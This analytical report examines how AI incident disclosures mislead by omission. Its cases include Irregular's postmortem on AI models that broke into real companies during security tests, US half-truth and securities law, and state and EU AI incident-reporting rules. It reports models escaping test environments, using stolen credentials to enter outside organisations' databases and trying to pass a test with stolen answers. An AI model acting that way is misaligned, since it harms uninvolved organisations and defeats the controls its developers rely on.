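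The same report shows that a total can almost double depending on what is counted. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse collected 8,019 notification filings for 2025, which came from 4,080 separate breaches. A newspaper could print either number under the headline "data breaches last year".

### Irregular's account of its own tests

Irregular is a start-up that runs security tests on AI models before their developers release them. By early August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during Irregular's tests. For *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked the company whether these three were the only clients affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was ongoing, declined to "go into further details", and said there were "no current open issues". The spokesperson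 would not say whether "issues" meant badly configured tests or undisclosed break-ins.

The company also stressed that this had not been a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In Benoit's terms, this is differentiation. It may be fair, but it is irrelevant to how many organisations the models had attacked.

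Later that month Irregular published a longer account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Irregular had built an exercise around a fictional company whose name turned out to match a real internet domain. The test environment was connected to the internet, and in some runs the models attacked the real company. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* gathered objections to the post, most of them from Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey.

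Irregular did not give the total number of incidents. It wrote of "a few interactions", "a handful of cases" and a domain that models had targeted "a limited number of times". Its only figure was a rate of "fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations". That could mean up to nine incidents in 100,000 simulations, or up to ninety-nine in a million. Irregular did not say how many simulations it had run or what made one "advanced".

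It was also hard to tell what Irregular was counting. It said the later disclosures referred to the same issue as the first, on 30 July, and were therefore "not materially separate incidents". Further down, it connected internet access to "many different recent incidents by multiple organizations". Both statements could be true if the second includes events at other organisations, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, although Woodward told The Record that they could not both be true. But on that reading, Irregular counts narrowly when discussing its own tests and more broadly when describing a problem shared by the whole industry.

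Woodward's other point, that incidents with the same root cause are still separate incidents, is stronger. A break-in at one company is an incident whether or not the same fault led to others elsewhere. Irregular's claim also covers only the disclosures after 30 July. Anthropic described three incidents that day, and Irregular's post examines only the one with the matching name.

There is still a good reason to count causes. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the public would learn something about the models if several laboratories independently lost control of them, whereas one badly configured test environment is a matter of supplier management. Irregular could have reported both the single cause and the number of organisations attacked.

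Woodward found three explanations for the mistake that he considered incompatible. Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the matching name, which implies that someone failed to follow a process. It said that the real domain "was not widely known" and that its initial review had missed the connection, which makes the mistake sound unavoidable. Among its lessons, it then warned that people keep registering new domains, which suggests that the match may have arisen after the review. The first two can both be true, because a careless check is likely to miss an obscure domain. The third appears only as general advice, and Irregular never says that this domain was new. It could have removed the doubt by giving the year it wrote the exercise and the year the domain was registered, without naming the company that was attacked.

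The most misleading sentence in the post is probably Irregular's statement that it had "no evidence" that anyone had broken into a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. Irregular's customers are the AI developers. The organisations that the models attacked were not customers, and Irregular says later in the post that models extracted credentials and gained access to a production database. A hurried reader, used to breach notices in which "customers" are the people whose data is at risk, could easily conclude that nobody had lost anything. Woodward thought the sentence was "probably true as intended" but potentially misleading because of where it appeared. Its placement also has an innocent explanation. The previous sentence says that the incident "involved a few of our customers", which someone might otherwise take to mean that models had hacked Anthropic or OpenAI.

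Several sentences in the post leave out who acted. Internet access "was unintentionally made available", and "Required steps have been taken to notify the affected parties." The post addresses in two places whether the attacked organisations knew, although The Record reported that Irregular had not said. Readers still cannot tell who informed the organisations, when, or how many organisations there were.

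A sentence can leave out the person responsible even when its verb is active. In a passage from *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI wrote that a "misconfiguration allowed models to access the public internet". The subject is a fault, and the sentence doesn't identify who caused it. Anthropic called the cause a "misunderstanding", which spreads the blame without specifying who misunderstood whom. Many engineering teams sensibly keep names out of their incident reports so that colleagues will admit mistakes. A company can do this and still identify the team or job responsible, as Irregular did when it wrote that its engineering team had chosen the fictional name.

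### The missing fourth customer

At the top of the post, Irregular said it had waited for public comments "from all relevant customers". A reader in August would have concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only customers involved. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during an Irregular test in May. Constantin reported that Irregular then said the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue and that it had told all four in late July. So Irregular already knew about Google when it wrote "all relevant customers" and when it declined to answer Martin's question.

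Google had chosen not to disclose the incident. *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo M R, 2026) reports that Google made it public only after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*. Google said that the event had not warranted disclosure because the model did no damage and withdrew once it identified the mistake. Irregular may have owed its client confidentiality, but writing "the customers that have chosen to comment" would have kept Google's name secret without implying that there were no others.

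Readers had one clue in August, lower in the post, where Irregular said it had chosen the date so that it and "some of the relevant parties" could complete their disclosures. Anyone who compared "some" with the earlier "all" had reason to ask whether other parties were involved.

Irregular did not respond to The Record's questions about its findings. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg on 3 November that the tests had run without properly configured isolation controls, and mentioned time pressure. Lahav also said that Irregular had corrected the problem "that day", presumably meaning the day it found the fault. Google's incident dates from May and Meta's from early July, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that the connection was open for only one day. Irregular was still preparing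 a promised white paper on testing practices and had not announced a publication date.

### Could an outsider show that the sentence is wrong?

Woodward's broadest complaint was that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. If only the company could make that observation, readers have to take the statement on trust.

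| What Irregular claimed | What would show it wrong | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Models went after the real domain in "a handful of cases" | Nothing definite, since "handful" has no fixed upper limit | Nobody |
| Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations | The total numbers of incidents and simulations | Irregular, and each client for its own tests |
| Irregular had "no evidence" of a breach at a customer | Evidence already in Irregular's possession | Irregular, or a court that obtained its files |
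| The affected parties had received notice | An attacked organisation that had heard nothing | That organisation, if it learned of the attack some other way |
| All relevant customers had commented publicly | Another affected customer that had stayed silent | Anyone, once that customer came forward |

If a customer discovered a breach, that would not disprove Irregular's "no evidence" claim, because Irregular could reply that it hadn't known about the breach. The discovery would have disproved the claim if Irregular had written "no customer suffered a breach" instead.

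Woodward was therefore nearly right. Outsiders could in principle contradict the claims about notification and about customers' comments, and Google's admission tested the claim about comments. Irregular could still argue that Google was not "relevant", a word it had never defined, but that is hard to maintain because Irregular had described all four cases as one issue.

The difficulty goes beyond incident reports. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk and safety that others can "cleanly" verify or falsify.

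A disclosure can be more definite. In October 2026, AI agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. The summary of Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* gave the number of events (three), the month and the name of the outside evaluator involved, Trajectory Labs. It also stated without qualification that "No private data was accessed." Trajectory Labs could use its own records to challenge the count, and a single leaked file could disprove the statement about private data. But Epoch AI was the target, so it had less to fear from an exact count than a company whose own test had gone wrong.

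A company that doesn't yet know enough to be definite can still give outsiders something to check. In its honest statement of 4 March, Ferrow gives no total but promises one by 11 March, so on 12 March anybody can see whether it kept its word.

A sentence that readers can check can also mislead them. Staff at Northgate could confirm that Ferrow had restored their records within four hours, but they would learn nothing about the other eleven clinics.

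## When does the law treat a true statement as deceptive?

Ferrow's sentence about restoring Northgate's records was accurate, but accuracy alone would not protect the company in an American court. Under the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, people doing business usually have no duty to volunteer what they know, but once they speak, they must not mislead by telling only part of the truth. Section 529 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US common law by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute, gives a standard wording of this rule. Langevoort's *Half-Truths* (1999) quotes the section, under which a statement "stating the truth as far as it goes" is fraudulent if the speaker knows or believes that it is materially misleading without some further fact.

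In *Kraft v. Lowe*, a seller told a buyer that the plumbing was all right. It worked, but it drained into a septic tank, and the owner would eventually have to pay a substantial sum to connect it to the public sewer. The court applied the half-truth rule, reasoning that the seller knew about the missing connection and must have known that a buyer would care. In *Kannavos v. Annino* (1969), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court remarked that half-truths "may be as actionable as whole lies", meaning that the victim can sue over either.

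A direct question can also change how the law treats silence. *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure* (Langevoort, 2025) describes a case about a tobacco buyer named Organ, who learned that the War of 1812 had ended, which would raise prices. He bought a large amount from a merchant named Laidlaw without mentioning the peace. In 1817 the US Supreme Court held that Organ had no duty to share the news. But Organ had kept quiet when Laidlaw asked whether there was any news, so the Court sent that part of the case back for a decision on whether he had taken unfair advantage.

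Section 551 of the Restatement sets out when a person must disclose information. According to the handbook chapter *Negligent Nondisclosure*, these occasions include when disclosure is needed to keep a partial, ambiguous or earlier statement from misleading. The rule on earlier statements would cover Ferrow's honest statement of 4 March once the company knew the full count. But a company owes this duty to the other side in a business deal, not to everyone who visits its website.

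Anyone suing for fraud must prove much more than that a statement was misleading. Massachusetts's jury instructions, *Misrepresentation* (2021), list six things a plaintiff must prove, including that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility, and that the listener reasonably relied on it.

### What Rule 10b-5 forbids

Most of the recent American decisions on half-truths come from lawsuits by investors. These suits rely on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, wrote to prevent fraud in the buying and selling of securities such as shares. Part (b) of the rule forbids untrue statements of material fact. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission would make the "statements made" misleading "in the light of the circumstances under which they were made". Whether a sentence is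 lawful can therefore depend on its setting.

Investors who sue must establish several elements. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court one level below the Supreme Court, lists them in *Newtyn Partners, LP v. Alliance Data Systems Corporation* (2026).

| Element | What investors must show |
|---|---|
| Connection with a trade | The deception concerned a purchase or sale of securities |
| Misleading statement | A particular sentence was false, or misled because of what it left out |
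| Materiality | The fact would have mattered to a reasonable investor |
| Scienter | The speaker meant to deceive or was reckless |
| Reliance | The investors justifiably relied on the statement |
| Loss | The deception caused their loss |

The SEC can enforce the rule without proving reliance or loss.

Private lawsuits often end early because investors must identify each misleading statement, explain why it misled, and give facts that support a strong inference of scienter. That inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Most of the appeals described below concern this early stage, when judges assume that the investors' factual allegations are true. If the investors win, their case can continue, but they have not yet proved that the company deceived them.

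### Why silence can be safer than a half-truth

The leading decision on silence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary ran large tanks for storing liquids, including a heavy fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule capping sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41%.

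Moab Partners, an investor, sued. SEC regulations require companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their income, and Moab argued that Macquarie had broken Rule 10b-5 by leaving this one out. The appeals courts had disagreed about whether such an omission alone was enough, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that it was not. Investors must point to a statement by the company that the omission made misleading.

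In Justice Sotomayor's opinion, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't mention it has made a pure omission, while a child who eats a whole cake and admits only to having had dessert has told a half-truth. A seller of land also tells a half-truth by mentioning two planned roads nearby but not a third that might cut across the property, because the buyer will assume that the list is complete.

The Court drew support from section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statements that companies file before offering shares to the public. Unlike Rule 10b-5(b), section 11 expressly penalises leaving out facts that a company must state. The SEC can still act against a company that ignores its disclosure regulations, but investors cannot use Rule 10b-5(b) to sue over silence alone.

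The Court did not decide what counts as a "statement made", when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, or whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover pure omissions. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, that court dismissed the claims based on pure omission but revived those based on half-truths, so the lawsuit continued (*Moab Partners, L.P. v. Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation*, 2024).

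Langevoort thinks the Court drew the line in the wrong place. If a company describes two threats to its business under a heading where the rules require it to list them all, investors will assume there is no third, just as the buyer of the land did. The Court rejected a similar argument because it would turn every omission from a required report into a half-truth. The comparison is persuasive when a company gives what looks like a complete list, but it doesn't apply when a company openly refuses to give one. Langevoort accepts that such a company may break the disclosure rules without deceiving anyone.

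An AI company that reports two break-ins and conceals a third could face a half-truth claim, but if it conceals all three, investors may have no statement to challenge. Taken by itself, Google's initial decision not to disclose Gemini's break-ins would be a pure omission. Fraud law does little to discourage that choice, although some AI laws now require companies to report certain incidents.

### How closely must the missing fact match?

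Almost any fact about a company relates in some way to almost anything the company says. At the *Macquarie* hearing, the company's lawyer proposed that a statement could mislead only if the omitted fact was similar to it in both subject and specificity. Moab's lawyer argued that the same subject was enough, and wanted courts to define subjects broadly. According to *Half-Truths* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Katten, the Sixth Circuit was the first court to rule in those terms on how closely an omitted fact must match the statement.

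The case concerned Loyalty Ventures, which ran a Canadian rewards scheme called AIR MILES. Its second-largest customer, the grocer Sobeys, said in early 2021 that it intended to leave by the end of 2022. Loyalty's parent company halved the annual fee, and in return Sobeys postponed its earliest exit date. Later that year the parent made Loyalty a separate company. Loyalty's registration statement cited "deep, long-standing relationships" with customers including Sobeys, but didn't mention Sobeys's plan to leave or the discount. When Sobeys announced its departure in June 2022, Loyalty's shares fell 45% in a day. The company filed for bankruptcy the following March.

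The judges dismissed the investors' claim. They considered the boast puffery, meaning vague corporate praise, and thought no reasonable investor would rely on it. They also held that the omitted facts must have "a reasonably close fit" with what the company said. A general remark about relationships did not suggest anything about the terms of one contract. They contrasted this with an earlier case about the tyre maker Bridgestone, where a statement of confidence in the tyres' safety had required the company to disclose evidence that they were unsafe.

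In its commentary, Katten welcomes the test because it stops investors from defining a subject so broadly that it covers any omission. But the test also gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that says "Our testing is world-class" has to reveal less than one that says "Our model did not leave the test environment", although readers learn more from the second sentence. Some of the wording that Woodward complained about in Irregular's post, such as "a handful of cases", is hard for outsiders to check because it is vague, and it may be hard to attack in court for the same reason.

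### When is a missing fact important enough?

The Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute about documents that a company had sent to shareholders before a vote. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The fact need not have changed the investor's decision. A company does not have to disclose everything that somebody might find interesting, because too many trivial facts could obscure the important ones.

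In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied this definition to Rule 10b-5. Basic had publicly denied negotiating a merger while it was holding talks. Because the merger might never have happened, the Court said that judges should consider both the probability of an uncertain event and its size. By the same reasoning, even a modest chance that a company will lose its largest contract over an AI incident could matter to investors.

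*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned reports that some users of a cold remedy had lost their sense of smell. The manufacturer argued that the reports were immaterial because they were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to set a numerical threshold, since doctors and regulators also act on other kinds of evidence. An AI company would therefore be unwise to assume that three break-ins are immaterial because it ran a million tests. If the break-ins show that its controls can fail, investors may learn more from them than from the failure rate.

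The test still excludes facts that are too uncertain. *Boyd v. Northern Biomedical Research Inc* (2026), the State Bar of Michigan's summary of a Sixth Circuit decision, describes a founder who sold his remaining shares to the company's other owners. They had not told him they were in contact with a venture capital firm, which later invested and raised the company's value. The court found that at the time of the sale the owners and the firm had agreed only to establish a relationship, which was not material under federal law. The founder did better with some of his claims under Michigan's common law, which imposed a stricter duty on the buyers.

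### Opinions that leave out their basis

Companies often begin a reassurance with "we believe". The phrase makes a sentence harder to prove false, because a speaker can sincerely hold an opinion that turns out to be wrong. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court explained how a sincere opinion can still mislead.

Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The US government later sued it, alleging illegal payments. Investors said Omnicare had left out facts that undermined its stated belief, including internal doubts about whether the contracts were lawful.

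In *Omnicare*, the Court held that a reasonable investor may take an opinion to imply something about how the speaker reached it. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, readers will probably assume that it made a meaningful inquiry. The statement could mislead them if the company had consulted no lawyer, or if its own lawyers had advised the opposite. But readers also know that serious opinions often rest on mixed evidence, so a company doesn't mislead them merely by leaving out one fact that points the other way. Investors who sue must identify particular facts about the basis of the opinion, which the Court called "no small task". The Court decided the case under section 11, but lower courts have also applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

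If Ferrow writes "We believe no patient data was copied", readers can reasonably expect that somebody has checked. The sentence would mislead them if Ferrow had kept no relevant logs, or if its security team had examined the logs and reached the opposite conclusion. It wouldn't necessarily mislead them if one engineer out of ten had doubts, and the cases between these are harder to judge.

### Warnings about things that have already happened

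US-listed companies describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports. Ferrow's warning that an agent "could delete records by mistake" would be typical. Appeals courts disagree about whether such a warning can mislead investors if the event has already happened.

In 2021, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed investors to proceed with claims that two quarterly reports from Alphabet, Google's parent company, had misled them. Before the first report, Google had discovered that a software fault exposed private data from its social network Google+. Both reports referred investors to Alphabet's earlier warnings about data security and said that the risks had not materially changed.

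Two years later, in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to Facebook's 2016 annual report. Facebook had warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business. According to the investors, it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. A lower court had dismissed the claim because the misconduct was already public, but the appeals judges said this "overlooks the reality of what Facebook knew" (The D&O Diary, *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy-Related Suit*, 2023). However, the investors failed to show scienter (intent to deceive or deliberate recklessness) for Facebook's statements about its own investigation of Cambridge Analytica.

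Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, asking whether a warning is misleading because it omits a past event, even if that event presents no known risk of future harm to the business (Facebook, 2024). The Justice Department, supporting the investors, called an incomplete statement of risk "a quintessential half-truth". Appeals judge Patrick Bumatay had dissented, arguing that Facebook's warnings did not claim it had been free of significant breaches. The Supreme Court heard argument but dismissed the case in late 2024 without deciding it. It issued no securities opinions in 2025, according to *3 Securities Litigation Trends To Watch In 2026* (Cosenza, Cording and Ekono, 2026).

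Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a company misleads investors when it warns that something could happen after it already has. In August 2025 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled in a case about the exercise-bike maker Peloton that a company may mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has materialised (National Law Review, *Second Circuit Opinion Highlights Need for Public Companies to Revisit Risk Disclosures*, 2025). The Sixth Circuit took the opposite approach in January 2026. The company in that case, Loyalty, had warned that losing any of its ten largest customers could reduce its revenue, although several had already left. The judges held that risk warnings concern the future, so a reasonable investor would not read "could" as a statement about the present.

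The alleged facts were strong in the Ninth Circuit's *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko Inc* (2026). Funko, which makes vinyl figurines, warned in May 2022 that failing to operate its information systems effectively could disrupt its business. According to the investors, workers at its new warehouse were by then tracking stock with spreadsheets and handwritten notes, and a manager estimated that half of the stock from its old warehouses had gone missing inside the building. The court revived the claims about this warning and about excess stock. In September 2026 it added a passage stressing that the harms "had already happened and were ongoing". It also thought it absurd to believe that Funko's chief executive and finance chief did not know.

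Investors still have to show that the company knew. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed a case against the solar company SunPower because investors had not plausibly alleged that it knew of a product defect when it published its warnings, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The SEC has settled with companies that described cyber risks as hypothetical after the SolarWinds intrusion.

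The Ninth Circuit's view is closer to how people ordinarily understand "could", although the Sixth Circuit has a point about experienced investors, who know that companies reuse old warnings.

### Consumer law asks less about the speaker

Consumer protection law focuses on how a statement affects its audience. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. It is material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the business intended to deceive or that anyone relied on the statement.

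The FTC, too, distinguishes between half-truths and silence. In *International Harvester* (1984), a manufacturer had not adequately warned farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors. The Commission decided that this was not deceptive, because silence about a rare danger did not create a misleading impression. It instead found the conduct unfair, a separate offence under the same law that requires the FTC to weigh the injury to consumers against any benefits. Individual consumers cannot sue under the FTC's statute, but many US states have their own consumer laws that let them sue.

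European law goes further on omissions. Article 7 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) covers a trader who leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or who hides it or gives it in an unclear, ambiguous or untimely way. The omission must be likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, which can include buying a product or keeping one. Authorities must take account of limits on space and time, so a short social media post need not contain everything if the trader supplies the rest elsewhere.

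Article 7 can apply to an omission even if it made no particular statement misleading, so it can cover some silences that Rule 10b-5(b) does not. But it applies only to practices directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. Ferrow's clinics are businesses, so they would have to rely on other law.

In April 2025, the United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations that had implemented the directive. It keeps the ban on misleading omissions. The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide that a company has broken the rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

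### Applying the tests to two sentences

Suppose Ferrow also sells a personal assistant app to the public. While Ferrow is testing a new model for the app, the model gets onto the internet and enters the database of Larch, a company with no connection to Ferrow. Ferrow's managers learn this on 2 June. On 5 June they post: "A model briefly reached the internet in testing. No customer data was affected."

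Both sentences are true. Larch is not a customer, and the model was online for only twenty minutes. But most readers would wrongly conclude that the model did nothing serious while online and that nobody's data was at risk.

The missing fact is also closely related to what Ferrow said. The first sentence describes what the model did in one test, and the entry into Larch's database was part of the same event. If Ferrow had published only that sentence, its lawyers could argue that it described the test environment's controls and made no claim about consequences. The reassurance in the second sentence weakens that argument and so increases Ferrow's legal risk, because it raises the subject of affected data but mentions only the group that escaped harm.

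Materiality depends on the audience. A clinic deciding whether to give Ferrow access to its patients' records would probably want to know that a Ferrow model had entered someone else's records. An investor would care if the incident threatened contracts, brought in regulators or revealed a weakness in Ferrow's controls. For a large company with many products, one quickly contained intrusion might not alter the total mix of information.

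The next step is to establish what Ferrow knew. Its managers had known about Larch for three days, which supports an inference of scienter if the same managers approved the post. The case would be weaker if the press officer had heard only about the internet connection and nobody senior had read the draft. If Ferrow had discovered the entry only on 8 June, the post would have been honest when published, and the dispute would be about whether Ferrow had to correct it.

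Different people could bring different claims, and each could fail at a different point.

| Who might complain | Rule | Where the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic that signed a contract after reading the post | Common-law fraud | It would have signed anyway, or has lost nothing |
| An investor | Rule 10b-5(b) | The managers lacked scienter, the fact was immaterial, or the investor did not trade in reliance on the post |
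| The FTC | Deception standard | The fact would not affect people's decisions about the app |
| A European consumer authority | Article 7 | The post was not closely enough connected with selling the app |
| Larch | Any of these | Larch did not rely on the post or buy anything from Ferrow |

Larch was the victim of the intrusion, but it has the weakest complaint about the post because the law of half-truths mainly protects people who make decisions based on a statement. Larch could still sue Ferrow over the break-in itself.

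The outcome would also depend on what Ferrow said and whether anyone had asked. If Ferrow had said nothing, investors would have no statement to challenge under Rule 10b-5(b), and other complainants would need to show that it had a duty to speak. If it had written only "We test our models to the highest standards", a court might dismiss the sentence as vague praise. If someone had asked Ferrow whether the model had entered any outside system, a vague reply would be harder to defend, at least if that person was about to do business with the company.

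Reliance is much harder to prove if Ferrow has no publicly traded shares. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court let investors presume that a share's price in an efficient market reflects public statements, so that people who trade at that price rely on them indirectly. Private shares have no such price, so their buyers must usually show that they knew of the statement and acted on it. In August 2025 the Sixth Circuit limited a separate presumption of reliance to cases mainly about omissions, according to Paul, Weiss' *Sixth Circuit Raises the Bar for Class Certification*. The same decision classed half-truths as misrepresentations, as Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Vacates Class Certification in Securities Fraud Lawsuit* explains, so the presumption would not help an investor misled by Ferrow's post.

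Rule 10b-5 does apply to private companies, though. The founder in *Boyd* was selling shares in a private company, and the court accepted that failing to disclose relevant information in such a sale could break federal law. If Ferrow sold new shares to a venture fund on 6 June and gave it the post as an account of the incident, the fund could have a strong claim.

### Criticising a statement without alleging fraud

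A reader of an incident disclosure doesn't have to prove scienter, reliance or loss, or consider the speaker's motives. The FTC's approach is a better model than Rule 10b-5 because it depends on what a reasonable person would understand from the disclosure and whether the difference between that and the truth matters.

Requiring a close fit also makes criticism more precise. A critic who writes "Ferrow hid the truth" starts an argument about motives, while one who writes "Ferrow said whose data was safe but not whose data the model reached" points to a gap that the company can fill with one fact. The critic should also explain why that fact matters and to whom, because otherwise the omission may be unimportant.

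Readers can also hold companies to a higher standard than the courts do. In *Newtyn*, the judges acknowledged that a savvy investor would "undoubtedly" have liked to know that three departing sponsors had been among the scheme's ten largest, but held that Rule 10b-5(b) did not require Loyalty to say so. A company that answers criticism of its disclosure by saying it met its legal obligations may be right and still have left out the fact its readers most needed.

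## What do AI laws say about reporting incidents and about misleading reports?

Fraud law mostly applies when a company has chosen to make a statement. Newer laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union also require AI developers to report certain incidents to a government.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

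The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules on reporting incidents. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls medical devices. A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets out how to do this.

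| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | Same definition | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model |
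| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harm |
| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Little more than the date and a short description | No list in the Article; a company may send an incomplete report first and complete it later | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model involved, response, root cause |
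| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The national authority where the incident happened | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Does the public see it? | No, only a yearly anonymised summary | No duty to publish it | No duty to publish it | No duty to publish it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by each member state | For breaking the Act itself, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

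The start date for Article 73 may change. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to as late as December 2027.

The American reports can be very brief. California's four-item list of contents, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, includes "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer could complete all four items without revealing how many organisations its model had entered or who first noticed the incident. The EU Code requires much more information, as well as an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

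California's *SB 53* also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models, including models the public never uses. Those summaries are confidential too.

### What the laws say about misleading statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" (quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*) about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists this ban alongside the reporting duties, but the ban isn't limited to reports, so it can also apply to a blog post or an interview.

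The word "misleading" covers half-truths. In other respects SB 53 is stricter than Rule 10b-5, because it applies even if nobody traded shares, relied on the statement or lost money. The state doesn't have to prove scienter either, although the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Lawmakers added that exemption while the bill was moving through the legislature, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also required actual harm for some kinds of reportable incident, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

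The exemption applies only if the company acted both in good faith and reasonably. If Ferrow's press officer had heard only about Northgate, the officer acted in good faith, but the company would still have to show that publishing without asking the engineers was reasonable. Under Rule 10b-5, an honest but careless speaker would usually not be liable.

The ban on misleading statements is narrower in subject because it concerns catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If Ferrow built frontier models, it could argue that its post about a model that "briefly reached the internet" concerned an ordinary security fault, not a catastrophic risk. That argument would be much weaker if Ferrow had also reported the event to the state as a critical safety incident. A developer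 that wants freedom in its public wording therefore has one more reason to decide that an incident is not reportable.

California can penalize a large developer for omitting information, but only if the law requires the company to report it. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, a large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to send a required document or for breaking its own framework, as well as for making a forbidden statement.

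New York's amended law explicitly prohibits materially false or misleading reports to the regulator, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026). The EU's wording is broader. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in response to a formal request. "Incomplete" would cover many answers that are accurate as far as they go, but the rule applies only to these requests, so it doesn't protect people who read the company's website.

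### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, used stolen credentials and broke into another company. Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the research institute LawAI, examined the definition of an incident that the California, New York and Illinois laws share. They concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that these laws arguably did not cover what OpenAI's models did.

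Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial loss was limited, so only the fourth kind could apply. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

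Arnold and Llerena found arguments for and against calling the models' behavior deceptive. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may just have used every means available, and in July no public information showed whether they had tried to hide what they did.

The condition about evaluations is easier to meet. The break-in happened during a test, but OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on a set task in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company.

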